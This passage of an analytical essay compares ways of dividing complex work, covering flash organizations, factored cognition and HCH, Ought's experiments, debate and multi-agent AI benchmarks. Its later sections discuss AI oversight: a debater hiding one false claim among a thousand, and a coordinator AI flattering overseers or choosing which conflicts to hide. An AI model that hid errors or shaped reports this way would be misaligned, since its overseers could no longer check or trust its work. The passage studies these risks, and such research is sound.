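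Much of the extra time came from people inventing work while they waited for a colleague. Designers on the self-managed teams worked almost two and a half times as long as those on the flash teams. The self-managed teams also did steps in the wrong order or skipped them. For example, they tested an early mockup on users but never evaluated the working prototype.

But the workflow saved labor more reliably than it saved time. One self-managed team worked closely together throughout and produced a good app at high cost. This was probably the team that cost $613, which finished in less than 12.5 hours of elapsed time, while every other team took more than 13.

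The experiment compared teams following a plan that the researchers had designed for this kind of job with self-managed teams that had no plan and had to divide the work as they went. The self-managed teams still finished, and their apps also met the researchers' standard for quality. Experts who had a clear sketch and could talk to each other managed without a boss, although inefficiently. Retelny and colleagues wrote that flash teams still had to be compared with teams led by a project manager.

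### From a fixed plan to a changeable one

The same research group moved from flash teams to flash organizations after its pilots with open-ended goals, which nobody could fully divide into tasks in advance, kept failing. Valentine and colleagues compared the flash team's fixed workflow to an assembly line. They did not report how many pilots they ran or how each one failed, so it's hard to judge how much the fixed workflow contributed to the failures.

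Their comparison also makes flash teams sound more rigid than the 2014 description does. A client could pause a flash team, change its structure and restart it, and teams could hire extra people. But in practice, flash teams that ran into trouble tended to keep to their existing tasks. Workers could ask for help but had no regular way to propose a different plan.

Valentine and colleagues designed flash organizations, in which hired experts work in a hierarchy that they can change during the project. They borrowed the idea of roles from film crews and disaster response teams. A microphone operator can work with a camera crew of strangers because each knows what the other's job involves. Roles give people some of the common ground they would otherwise have to build by working together. New members also got a guided introduction, lasting under five minutes, to the project, their role and the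 tasks before and after their own.

Each organization had a leader, who could appoint team leads. When a worker submitted a finished task, the person one level up either accepted it or returned it with comments. (Galbraith's exceptions traveled up a hierarchy in the same way.)

Members could also propose changes to the organization itself, using a method programmers use to change shared code. A member copied the current structure, creating a branch, and edited the copy, for example by adding a task, a role or a team. The person one level up then reviewed the proposal, known as a pull request. If the reviewer accepted it, Foundry merged the changes into the main version and hired anyone the new structure required. If one person had edited a task that another had deleted in the meantime, Foundry returned the conflict to the reviewer.

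Foundry could detect that kind of conflict because both people had changed the same item. It couldn't detect whether the results of two accepted tasks would fit together, so people still had to check.

### Three projects in six weeks

Valentine and colleagues tested the system with three leaders from outside their research group, none of whom was an expert in crowd work. Each leader received a budget and six weeks.

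| Project | Leader | Main product | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMS Trauma Report | A medical student | An app for ambulance crews to send patient details to the hospital | $46,191 |
| True Story | A team of card game makers | A storytelling card game with a mobile app | $6,650 |
| Enterprise Workshop Planning Portal | A member of an Accenture technology lab | A website for planning workshops with clients | $36,604 |

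Across the projects, 93 workers in 24 teams completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The median task took about three hours, much longer than a microtask. Automatic hiring took a median of about 14 minutes because the researchers had already recruited groups of workers who had passed a one-to-three-hour test task. When leaders interviewed candidates themselves, hiring took a median of 15 hours.

All three leaders were satisfied with the results, and three independent experts rated the products acceptable. The projects changed a great deal. On the ambulance app, the designers and programmers couldn't continue without a database and server, so the leader hired three people to build them. He then showed a prototype to users and learned that the app also had to handle severe injuries, which led to 15 new tasks. He wanted someone to check that the app complied with US medical privacy law, but Upwork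 had nobody with that expertise, so he hired a security engineer in Cairo to learn the rules and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer.

The Accenture project began with vague requirements. After users tried a prototype, the team had to redesign it and fell behind. The leader replaced a team lead who had trouble planning and hired more programmers. He also promoted a designer who led people well but whose mockups he disliked, and gave the designer's remaining work to others. Near the end he feared missing the deadline and exceeding the budget, and the project met its goal partly because he was able to reduce what the teams planned to deliver.

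### Twelve poets and a thirteenth

True Story's leaders wanted a short poem on each card and hired 12 poets to write them. They then realized that the poems should share a tone, so they hired another poet, as Chief Poetry Officer, to review the poems and make them consistent.

Writing the poems was pooled work, since a poet could finish one card without knowing what was on the next. The shared tone was a fit dependency, because the deck could be uneven even if every poem was good. The poets could have tried to agree on a tone among themselves, but 12 people form 66 pairs. A style guide would have taken less work if the leaders had known beforehand what tone they wanted, but they seem to have noticed the problem only once they had poems to read.

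The case also shows that different people can do separate parts of a manager's work. The leaders changed the plan when they created the new role, and the Chief Poetry Officer fitted the results together. None of them had to supervise the poets while they wrote.

### Who changed the plan?

The three organizations made 566 changes through pull requests. Valentine and colleagues write that leaders made 9.4% of them, team leads 68.2% and ordinary members 22.4%. But their percentages for each project imply that the figures for leaders and members are swapped. The counts below are calculated from the project percentages.

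| Project | Leaders | Team leads | Members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS Trauma Report | 24 | 311 | 0 | 335 |
| True Story | 24 | 54 | 35 | 113 |
| Enterprise portal | 79 | 21 | 18 | 118 |
| All three | 127 (22.4%) | 386 (68.2%) | 53 (9.4%) | 566 |

The text probably switches the overall figures for leaders and members, although the labels in the project figures could be wrong instead. The project descriptions don't settle which. As labeled, the figures for the ambulance app show no changes by members, which is hard to reconcile with the description of a marketing worker who created four pull requests, unless he was a team lead. If the labels are wrong, the project's leader made no changes, even though he is described as reorganizing a team.

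By either count, people with some authority made most of the changes, 90.6% in the project figures and 77.6% in the text. Flash organizations could differ widely in how much they depended on their leader. Team leads made 93% of the changes on the ambulance app, which accounts for most of their combined figure. On the Accenture project they made only 18%, and the organization's leader made two-thirds.

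These counts record who submitted a change, not who thought of it, and they give extra time for a task the same weight as a new team. They also don't show that all the changes were necessary, and some workers said they would have preferred more planning at the start and fewer changes later. When the work was mainly fixing small bugs, workers mostly stopped updating the task list and coordinated directly with each other, which Thompson would have called mutual adjustment.

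### Can any workflow be enough?

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argued more broadly that workflows constrain complex work. Their paper, first published in December 2017, contrasts teams that followed a workflow with role-based teams, whose members worked at the same time and made their own plans. According to *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a 1Cademy study note on the research, workers on the workflow teams sometimes saw a better solution but could not adopt it. The workflow also encouraged them to focus on their own step and lose sight of the final product.

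Other problems came from doing the steps in sequence. 1Cademy explains that someone working on an early step could make a design choice that didn't suit later ones, and that people had few chances to discuss it at the time. If a worker dropped out, everyone on later steps had to wait for a replacement. Replacement was considered a strength of flash teams in the 2014 experiment because a newcomer could follow the workflow. A clear plan does make it easier to replace someone, but it doesn't give the next person anything to do in the meantime.

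The role-based teams could discuss problems and respond to them as they arose. But 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* reports that these teams planned inconsistently, worked in a poor order and missed essential steps. The self-managed teams in the 2014 experiment had similar difficulties. The researchers therefore advised keeping workflows but letting workers edit them, and making it easier for workers to communicate.

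The argument that fixed workflows have a basic limit comes from situated action, an idea Lucy Suchman set out in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). People act in response to their circumstances, and a plan can't foresee all of these. *Workflow Systems* (Grinter, 2000) summarizes Suchman's view of a plan as a resource that helps people find their way, not a substitute for the activity itself. If complex work always brings unforeseen circumstances, and a workflow doesn't let workers respond to them, then no fixed workflow can be enough.

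The conclusion follows only for work where the surprises matter, and Grinter describes several reasons not to extend it further. Kjeld Schmidt distinguished plans people use as maps from plans they follow as scripts, and argued that large groups need scripts for some jobs, such as recording software bugs. John Bowers pointed out that uncertain work often has routine parts, and that people can use formal procedures flexibly. But Bowers and his colleagues studied a print shop where a workflow system took staff away from their work because they had to fit its model into their own way of working.

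In her own study of software development, from 1994 and 1995, Grinter found a more helpful system. She observed and interviewed developers who used a system that controlled changes to code, and did about 100 of the interviews at the company that made it. The system helped developers assemble the program, keep track of problems and see what their colleagues were doing because it made some steps formal and automatic.

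Flash organizations combined these two kinds of plan. The tasks could change at any time, but the procedure for changing them was fixed: copy the structure, edit it, send it one level up and wait for a decision. Such a procedure can still work when something unexpected happens, because it doesn't depend on what happened. The argument from situated action thus implies that somebody must be able to change the plan, but not that this person must be a manager.

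### Why did these projects succeed where microtasks failed?

Flash organizations differed from microtask projects in at least six ways, any of which could explain their better results, so those results don't show that crowds needed a hierarchy.

| What changed | In flash organizations | What we would expect if this was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Workers passed a skill test | Experts succeed even with small, separate tasks |
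| Pay and time | Hourly wages, typically $15 to $30, and tasks lasting hours | Microtask workers do much better with the same pay and time |
| Context | Workers could see the whole project | Explaining the project is enough |
| Communication | Everyone could use a shared chat | Teams that can talk succeed without a leader |
| Hierarchy | Leads reviewed work and made decisions | Teams without anyone in charge can't settle conflicts |
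| A changeable plan | Members could propose changes | The same teams fail if nobody may change the plan |

The deployment had no control group, so it can't separate these explanations. Valentine and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their thesis an "existence claim", meaning that flash organizations can complete complex, open-ended projects, not that they do so better than other arrangements. Three successful projects are enough for that claim if one accepts the reviewers' judgment of what counts as complex and successful, but they provide little evidence of how often such projects would fail.

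In the party-planning experiment, both kinds of team had experts, good pay and a chat window, and all six teams finished, so those conditions were enough without a hierarchy for a small app with a clear sketch. The failed pilots suggest that they weren't enough for open-ended projects. But flash organizations added the hierarchy and the changeable plan together, so even a careful comparison with the pilots couldn't show which of the two made the difference. Turkomatic, the earlier system in which workers planned the job, doesn't settle the question either, because it did better both with more knowledgeable workers and with requesters who edited the plan, according to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*.

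*Teams vs. Crowds* (2017) begins to separate such causes, using a large field experiment on an online platform to estimate how much incentives, individual ability and collaboration each contribute to solving a problem. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and found that bursts of activity, when members contributed at around the same time, strongly influenced the quality of the solutions. This favors the explanation based on communication. However, the groups produced the bursts themselves, and a group may become more active because it has already found a promising idea.

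Researchers could test all six differences at once. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and testing each combination with three teams would take 192 teams. Researchers could then judge each difference by comparing the 96 teams that had it with the 96 that didn't. At the average cost of a team in the party-planning experiment, about $360, the 192 teams would cost about $69,000, less than the $89,445 that the three flash organizations cost. But the party-planning app was too small and its goal too clear to test open-ended work well, and larger projects would cost far more.

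A smaller experiment could separate the effects of having a leader and being able to change the plan, which the pilots left unresolved. Researchers would hire similar experts for the same vaguely described project and vary only these two conditions. If a changeable plan matters more, teams with one should do well even without a leader. If authority matters more, leaderless teams should see what needs to change but fail to agree on it, as the Quench volunteers failed to agree on a sample. Alternatively, a leader might help only when the plan can change, because someone then has to choose between proposals.

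In a 2025 book for managers, Valentine and Bernstein use "flash teams" to mean what they had earlier called flash organizations, rather than teams with a fixed workflow. *Leading the Future of Work*, an essay drawn from the book, describes teams that recruit people within minutes, change direction when something unexpected happens, and use AI to help with recruiting and management. They also discuss these teams in *Flash Teams as the Future of Work* (2025), an article published by Upwork, which argues that traditional teams are too slow for the present pace of change. Upwork earns money when companies hire this way, so the article is better evidence of what the idea's supporters hope for than of how well it works. Using AI to help manage a team also adds a seventh difference, which would have to be tested separately from the other six.

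## Question trees and factored cognition, 2016 to 2026

Unlike members of a flash organization, workers in factored cognition cannot see the whole project or talk to anyone else working on it. Each gets one question and a short time to answer it. A worker whose question is too hard splits it into smaller ones for other workers, much as in Turkomatic.

### A machine that imitates its user

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Each imitated Hugh can therefore get help from another.

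If H(q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

Because M appears on both sides, more than one machine may satisfy the equation. For instance, if Hugh always repeats the question to the machine and reports what it tells him, any answer at all will do. Christiano acknowledged that HCH isn't uniquely defined in such cases and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions. Limiting the number of levels avoids the problem. Let HCH₀ be Hugh without a machine, and let each later version be Hugh with access to the one before:

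HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁).

Nobody can imitate a person perfectly, so Christiano also defined versions in which a trained model predicts what Hugh would say. These versions can be no more capable than the model. His training method, iterated amplification, builds that capability in stages. Several copies of a weak model work on a question together, and developers train a new model to imitate the group, then repeat the process with copies of the new model. In an exchange printed in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he explains that he wants to start with weak agents that do nothing dangerous internally and combine them into something more capable without adding anything dangerous.

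Here is a small tree for the museum's app:

```
What should the app look like?
├── What should the screens show?
│   ├── How do visitors want to browse?
│   └── How many photographs fit on a page?
└── What should the database record?
    ├── What do we know about each photograph?
    └── What may visitors add?
```

Two copies of Hugh who answer questions from the same parent do pooled work, since each contributes an answer without seeing the other's. The parent can also ask its questions in sequence, using the first answer to write the second question. But the two copies never talk to each other, so there is no mutual adjustment between them.

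Each parent manages its own question. It divides the question, combines the answers, and can try a different division if an answer is unexpected. Nobody manages the whole tree. The copy at the top knows the original question but sees only two answers, and it learns about the four questions at the bottom only through those answers.

Readers of Christiano's post noticed that if a lemma is useful in many places, copies in different branches may prove it thousands of times, because none of them knows that another has already done so. They also noticed that questions can go in circles, as when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A copy can detect this only if its parents pass down a record of the questions so far.

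One reader asked Christiano what a question tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person could ask ten subquestions and think for one day. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could refer to long texts, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* also identifies the one-day limit per copy as a bottleneck that such a system might not get past.

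A tree of that size contains 1,111,111,111 copies. If real workers replaced the copies, the answer would take ten days if every parent asked all ten questions at once. It would take about 3 million years if every parent had to wait for each answer before asking the next question, because only one worker would be active at a time. The tree's speed depends on how many of its subquestions are independent.

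### When two subquestions depend on each other

An app's screens and its database constrain each other, so dividing the app into one question about each creates a reciprocal dependency between two children that can't communicate. The parent can pass information between them by asking again.

| Round | Answer about the screens | Answer about the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let visitors browse by family | A third of the photographs have no names |
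| 2 | Browse by street | Staff can add streets to most photographs |
| 3 | Browse by street, with a page for the rest | Record the street, or "unknown" |

This takes six calls, and r rounds take 2r. Each call goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier calls, so the parent has to repeat whatever still matters from earlier rounds. The number of calls multiplies if pairs further down the tree also need repeated rounds. A tree that splits every question in two has eight questions at the third level below the top. If every pair at every level needs three rounds, that level has 6 × 6 × 6, or 216.

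More rounds don't guarantee agreement either. Suppose two children have to edit parts of the same sentence in a matching style, but start with different styles. If the parent tells each what the other chose and asks both to match it, they will swap styles in every round. The parent can prevent this by asking one child to choose and then telling the other to follow, which turns the reciprocal dependency into a sequential one. This works when either style is acceptable, but less well when the second child may discover that the first child's choice is impossible.

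The parent can instead ask for conditional answers, such as the best screens for each possible database. If the app has three components with ten options each, each child must answer for all 100 combinations of the other two, which makes 300 answers in all. With five components, each child must cover 10,000 combinations. The parent still has to search the answers for a combination that works for every component.

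A general rule can shorten this list. If the database designer answers that visitors can browse by any detail the museum knows for at least 90% of the photographs, the screen designer doesn't need a separate answer for each option. In effect, the child has proposed an interface. As with modular products, somebody has to know enough about both sides to choose the interface.

### Pointers, messages and cost

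When Christiano made his guess, he assumed that copies could use pointers, which are short references to texts of any length. Suppose the museum has 40 boxes of letters. Without pointers, a copy who wants help with the letters must include them all in the question, and nobody can read 40 boxes in a day. A pointer lets the copy write "see box 12" instead, and the next copy can read one page of that box or pass the reference on. Researchers call the version with pointers strong HCH and the version without them weak HCH.

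*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* works out what both versions could compute in principle, and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), improves the result for the weak version. The proofs assume that training produces a perfect machine and that Hugh can reliably solve any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Under these assumptions, weak HCH can answer any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle in exponential time, and strong HCH can answer any that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually.

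In the follow-up's proof, the tree imitates a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To find the computer's state after ten steps, a copy asks for the state after nine steps and the symbols on either side of the computer's position on the tape, then works out the tenth step. The copies who receive those questions ask about step eight. If nobody reuses an answer, following the computer for ten steps can take almost 14,000 questions, and 20 steps can take about 93 million.

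In principle, the tree could settle any conflict between the screens and the database by working through the designers' whole conversation, one message at a time, but it would soon need impossibly many questions.

One commenter argued that if real machines can't solve problems that take more than polynomial time, nobody can build the perfect machine in these proofs, and the safety arguments may not apply to any machine that people do build. Another replied that it's still useful to know what would happen in the ideal case. He also pointed out that polynomial time doesn't mark the limit of what people can do, since he could solve small examples of a problem that computer scientists consider hard but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which they consider easy.

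Some descriptions of strong HCH also let copies message each other directly or write to a shared memory. The two children could then agree on streets without going through their parent, and a copy that proved a lemma could save it there for the others. This saves a lot of calls, but a parent who reads only the final answers can no longer see how the children reached them.

### Ten minutes at a time

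A tree with perfect copies of Hugh is a thought experiment, but researchers could test whether people can do useful work with so little context. Ought lists several attempts among its projects, including software for splitting questions recursively and an experiment called relay programming.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. A player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then passed the notes and code to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The paper reports that the teams solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

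One player later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, just reading it took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

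Adding players helps only if each one can catch up before their turn ends. Suppose a puzzle would take one person two hours, and each new player needs six minutes of a ten-minute turn to catch up. That leaves four minutes of progress per turn, so the team needs 30 players and five hours of work. If catching up takes all ten minutes, no number of players will solve the puzzle. Players can reduce the reading time by spending some turns tidying the notes, and in at least one document they decided to do this.

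One of the organizers said the experiment hadn't been very informative about factored cognition. The groups found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay also tested a chain rather than a tree. No player could hand out three subproblems and combine the answers, so the results mostly show how hard it is to pass context from one stranger to the next.

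### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then moved from producing answers to checking them. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones.

An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for it. At least four judges rated each step. If their combined rating for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

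Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It compared three versions of each argument: the claim alone, the claim with quotes, and the claim with subclaims and quotes.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| Claim and quotes | 36% | 82% | 65% |
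| One step of the argument with subclaims | 42% | 91% | 69% |

(The counts behind the first two rows add up to 51 arguments, not 49.)

Rejecting every claim would have classified about 51% correctly, so the full arguments helped. But Ought chose the rules for combining the ratings separately for each row, after seeing the data. With another plausible rule, only 60% of the accepted claims with subclaims were true, and 59% of all classifications were correct. Judges disagreed so much that Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought also couldn't say whether adding subclaims made a significant difference.

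In one of the errors, the meaning of the quotes depended on text that the judge couldn't see. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotes supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made their age clear, such as a mention that one character had finished college, but no short quote contained enough of these remarks to correct the impression.

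In another argument, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that people could see it. They all looked relevant, and the judges didn't notice that none of them supported the most important part of the claim, that the reviewer was excited about the politics. Under one of the rules Ought tried, the method accepted nine false claims, and for eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence of this kind.

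Ought expected larger trees to help because each step could be simpler. Larger trees would also give judges more chances to reject a true claim. If judges accept each valid step with an independent probability of 90%, a four-step argument passes 66% of the time and a 50-step argument passes about 0.5% of the time. For the 50-step argument to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept 99.8% of valid steps.

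An early test of a language model shows the same pattern. According to EleutherAI's blog, GPT-3 solved 66% of simple arithmetic problems when it worked one step at a time and 15% when it answered directly. On problems with three levels of brackets, accuracy fell to 17% with steps and 1.6% without. Splitting the problems made each step easier, but the steps were still not reliable enough to chain together.

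### A false claim that nobody can find

Better judges wouldn't remove every difficulty. Debate is another proposed way to supervise AI, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) starts from a simple recursive form of debate. Debater A splits a question into subquestions and answers each one. Debater B picks an answer to dispute, and A then has to split that subquestion further.

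The debate method assumes that debater B can find the weak point in debater A's argument. In an obfuscated argument, A splits the question into subquestions so that exactly one of the answers is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which.

For example, suppose A claims that a very large number is prime. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. If the number is the product of two large primes, the smaller one lies in one of the ranges, so one claim is false. B may know that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding a factor. But to identify the false claim, B would have to find the factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. If B picks a range at random, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains the factor. A judge who sees only the chosen range has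 no reason to doubt A.

People can see this error only by looking across the branches. Taken one at a time, all 1,000 claims look equally good, but they can't all be true. In the clash between the app's screens and database, each answer may be fine by itself, and a parent who compares the two can find the conflict. Here, though, comparing the answers doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

In prover-estimator debate, B estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to point to the false one. If B gives every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, the estimates add up to one expected error among the 1,000 claims, which fits what B knows about the number. A can gain only by showing where B's estimates are off, which would require telling the false claim from the others. A cannot do this, and the same inability protected the original argument. The solution relies on computational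 indistinguishability, which means that no feasible computation can separate the two kinds of claim.

The result is a theorem about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show how trained models or human judges would perform. The new method stops A from winning by hiding an error, which is enough if the judge only needs to know whether to believe A, but it doesn't locate the factor. It also gives B a slightly wider view than a judge of single steps has, because B must consider all the claims under one parent together.

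### A million moves

By 2025, language models could carry out much longer decompositions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made them all without an error, and each agent had only one move to work out.

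A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average. To have a 50% chance of finishing without an error, it could get only about one move in 1.5 million wrong. Errors are easier to correct in the puzzle than in Ought's film reviews, because each move has one right answer that several agents can work out independently, without interpreting anything.

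MAKER shows that a very long chain of tiny jobs can be reliable. The experiment deliberately isolated execution from planning. Each agent received the overall strategy in its prompt along with the current position of the disks, so no agent had to work out how to divide the problem, and the experiment leaves open how a system would find the strategy. The work was also sequential, and the positions of 20 disks fit on one line that contains everything the next agent needs. A team building the museum's app can't summarize its work so completely, because what matters about the screens depends on what the database designer learns next.

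### Models that divide their own questions

Recursive language models divide more of the work themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that explores a long document instead of reading it all at once. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes the model as reading fragments, extracting information, calling itself on subquestions and adding the results to a growing summary. On OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts, the system still did well with a million tokens (words or pieces of words), while models that read everything in one pass had become much worse by that length.

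*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter version that is very close to Hugh's tree. The model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer to the parent. Only one context is active at a time, and the model sees nothing outside it. This keeps the model from reading too much but doesn't make it faster, unlike a tree whose parents ask all their questions at once.

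These systems and experiments got their divisions in different ways.

| Work | Who divided it | How the pieces were linked |
|---|---|---|
| Relay programming | The players, as they went | Sequential, with incomplete notes |
| Film review arguments | Experts who had read the whole review | Meaning spread across the text |
| Tower of Hanoi | The researchers, in advance | Sequential, with complete handoffs |
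| Long documents | The model, while it worked | Mostly separate questions about a fixed text |

The long-document result is the best evidence here that a system can discover a useful division for itself. But the text stays the same whatever the model asks about it, so one call can't make another call's answer out of date, whereas the two halves of the museum's app do this to each other. The model at the top can also return to any part of the document, so it has something like Hugh's pointers. These tests don't show whether a model could divide work whose parts keep changing one another.

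### Can people check a coordinator?

The obvious remedy for missed connections between parts of a task is a coordinator who sees all the parts. A coordinator who had read the whole film review would have known that the activists weren't in high school, and one responsible for both halves of the app could choose streets without sending three rounds of questions. Systems in which one AI agent directs others use this remedy.

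But factored cognition was meant to spare people from trusting such a judgment. If a coordinator reads 500 pages and decides that two parts of a plan conflict, a person who sees one page can't tell whether the decision was right. People may be able to check every small step easily but not the decision that matters most. If the coordinator is an AI system more capable than its overseers, the overseers again have to trust a judgment they can't check.

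A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* compared the hope for factored cognition to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an outsider can follow what is happening by reading the official paperwork. He added that training doesn't produce this by default. People in a real bureaucracy tell the boss what the boss wants to hear, and trained systems have similar incentives. A coordinator with a wide view would have more room to shape answers this way than a worker with one small question.

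Supporters of a coordinator can answer that a decision may be much easier to check than to make. If three components have ten options each, the coordinator may have to search 1,000 combinations. Judges need only three small comparisons to confirm that the chosen combination fits together: screens with database, screens with uploads, and database with uploads. Twenty components would need 190 comparisons, which would be tedious, but the work could still be divided into small jobs.

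Checking components in pairs works if all the conflicts occur between pairs and the coordinator has listed every component. It can't rule out a better combination. If the list left out a component, such as uploads, it would still pass every check, and Ought's judges were worst at noticing that something was missing. Someone would have to compare the list with the original request, which may require the wide view that the small checks were supposed to replace.

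Another compromise is to let the coordinator see all the work but only report possible conflicts, which other workers then examine. A false report wastes some of their time, while a missed conflict leaves the result no worse than it would have been without a coordinator, unless the workers have stopped looking for conflicts themselves. A dishonest coordinator could still choose which conflicts to hide, but it couldn't change an answer directly.

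That arrangement helps only with fitting results together, not with changing the plan when the original question was badly divided. If someone reports that two answers clash, judges know which two to compare. But a proposal to divide the app by type of visitor instead of into screens and database affects every answer below it, so judges can't evaluate it from any single branch.

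## Experiments comparing ways to coordinate AI agents

People's ability to check a coordinator matters only if the coordinator improves the work. Researchers can test whether coordinators improve work more easily with AI agents than with people. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action. Researchers can give the same task to one agent, to several agents working as peers, and to a team with an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among the others, reviews their results and combines them. They can repeat the comparison hundreds of times, whereas the flash team experiment had only six teams.

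Early systems were LLM chains, which the 2023 survey by Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues compared to crowd workflows. Chains share the main weakness of those workflows, which is that their steps are fixed beforehand. Agents can react to what they find and message each other, so they can also coordinate while they work.

### What changes when the workers are copies

Dividing work is easier in some ways when the workers are copies of one model. Software can send a project explanation to 100 agents at once, although each agent uses some computing power to read it. Copies also start with the same general knowledge, so none of them has to learn separately how databases work.

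Shared habits can help or hurt coordination between copies of an AI agent. Two copies shortening a sentence, as Soylent's workers did, might choose matching styles without discussing it, but two copies looking for something to do might also choose the same subtask. Voting helps less if the copies tend to make the same mistakes, and it doesn't help at all if they always do.

Once copies start working, they see different things and have to tell each other about them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one record, while a team has to compress that record into messages, which loses information. A team with a fixed computing budget also has to split it among its agents.

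Suppose four agents share a budget of 40 steps, ten each. If each agent uses two steps for messages, 32 remain for the work. The team can answer four separate eight-step questions in the time it takes to do ten steps, while a single agent needs 32. But if the job is one chain of 32 steps, the team takes 40 and may lose information at each of its three handoffs. If work on one part of the job keeps changing the others, two messages per agent may not be enough, and each extra message leaves one less step for the work.

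Applied to these premises, Thompson's three kinds of interdependence give the following predictions.

| Kind of work | Several agents compared with one | Orchestrator compared with peers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Faster, and perhaps more thorough | Little difference once somebody has divided the work |
| Sequential | No faster, and worse if handoffs lose information | Little benefit, and more messages |
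| Reciprocal | Worse unless messages carry every important decision | Better if the orchestrator understands both parts |

These predictions assume that one agent can handle the whole job. A job that involves more documents than one agent can read has to be divided, whatever its structure.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. A revised version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five designs. The five designs were a single agent; independent agents, with software that joined their answers without comparing them; peers that debated for three rounds; an orchestrator with three workers that could not communicate with each other; and a hybrid, which added some communication among the workers.

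The table shows the average share of tasks that four of the designs completed.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 0.349 | about 0.55 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | about 0.56 | 0.664 | 0.621 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | about 0.21 | 0.347 | 0.319 |
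| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.322 | 0.278 |

(The approximate scores and the orchestrator's score on BrowseComp-Plus are calculated from reported percentage changes. The peers' score on Terminal-Bench is an average of the results for each model.)

The first two rows fit the predictions for pooled and sequential work. A financial question often divides into parts that agents can research separately. In one example, an orchestrator assigned regulatory news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly.

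In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

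Despite this result, dividing sequential work can succeed. MAKER divided more than a million sequential moves among agents and completed them without an error, but each handoff contained everything the next agent needed.

Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Finance Agent scored 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, so the score could hardly have predicted that teams would do so well on Finance Agent and so badly on PlanCraft. They concluded that team performance depended on whether a task divides into parallel parts. However, they based the complexity score partly on how much worse teams had done, and they explained the contrast after seeing the results. A fairer test would be to list each task's dependencies before any agent tried it.

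### How much did the orchestrator add?

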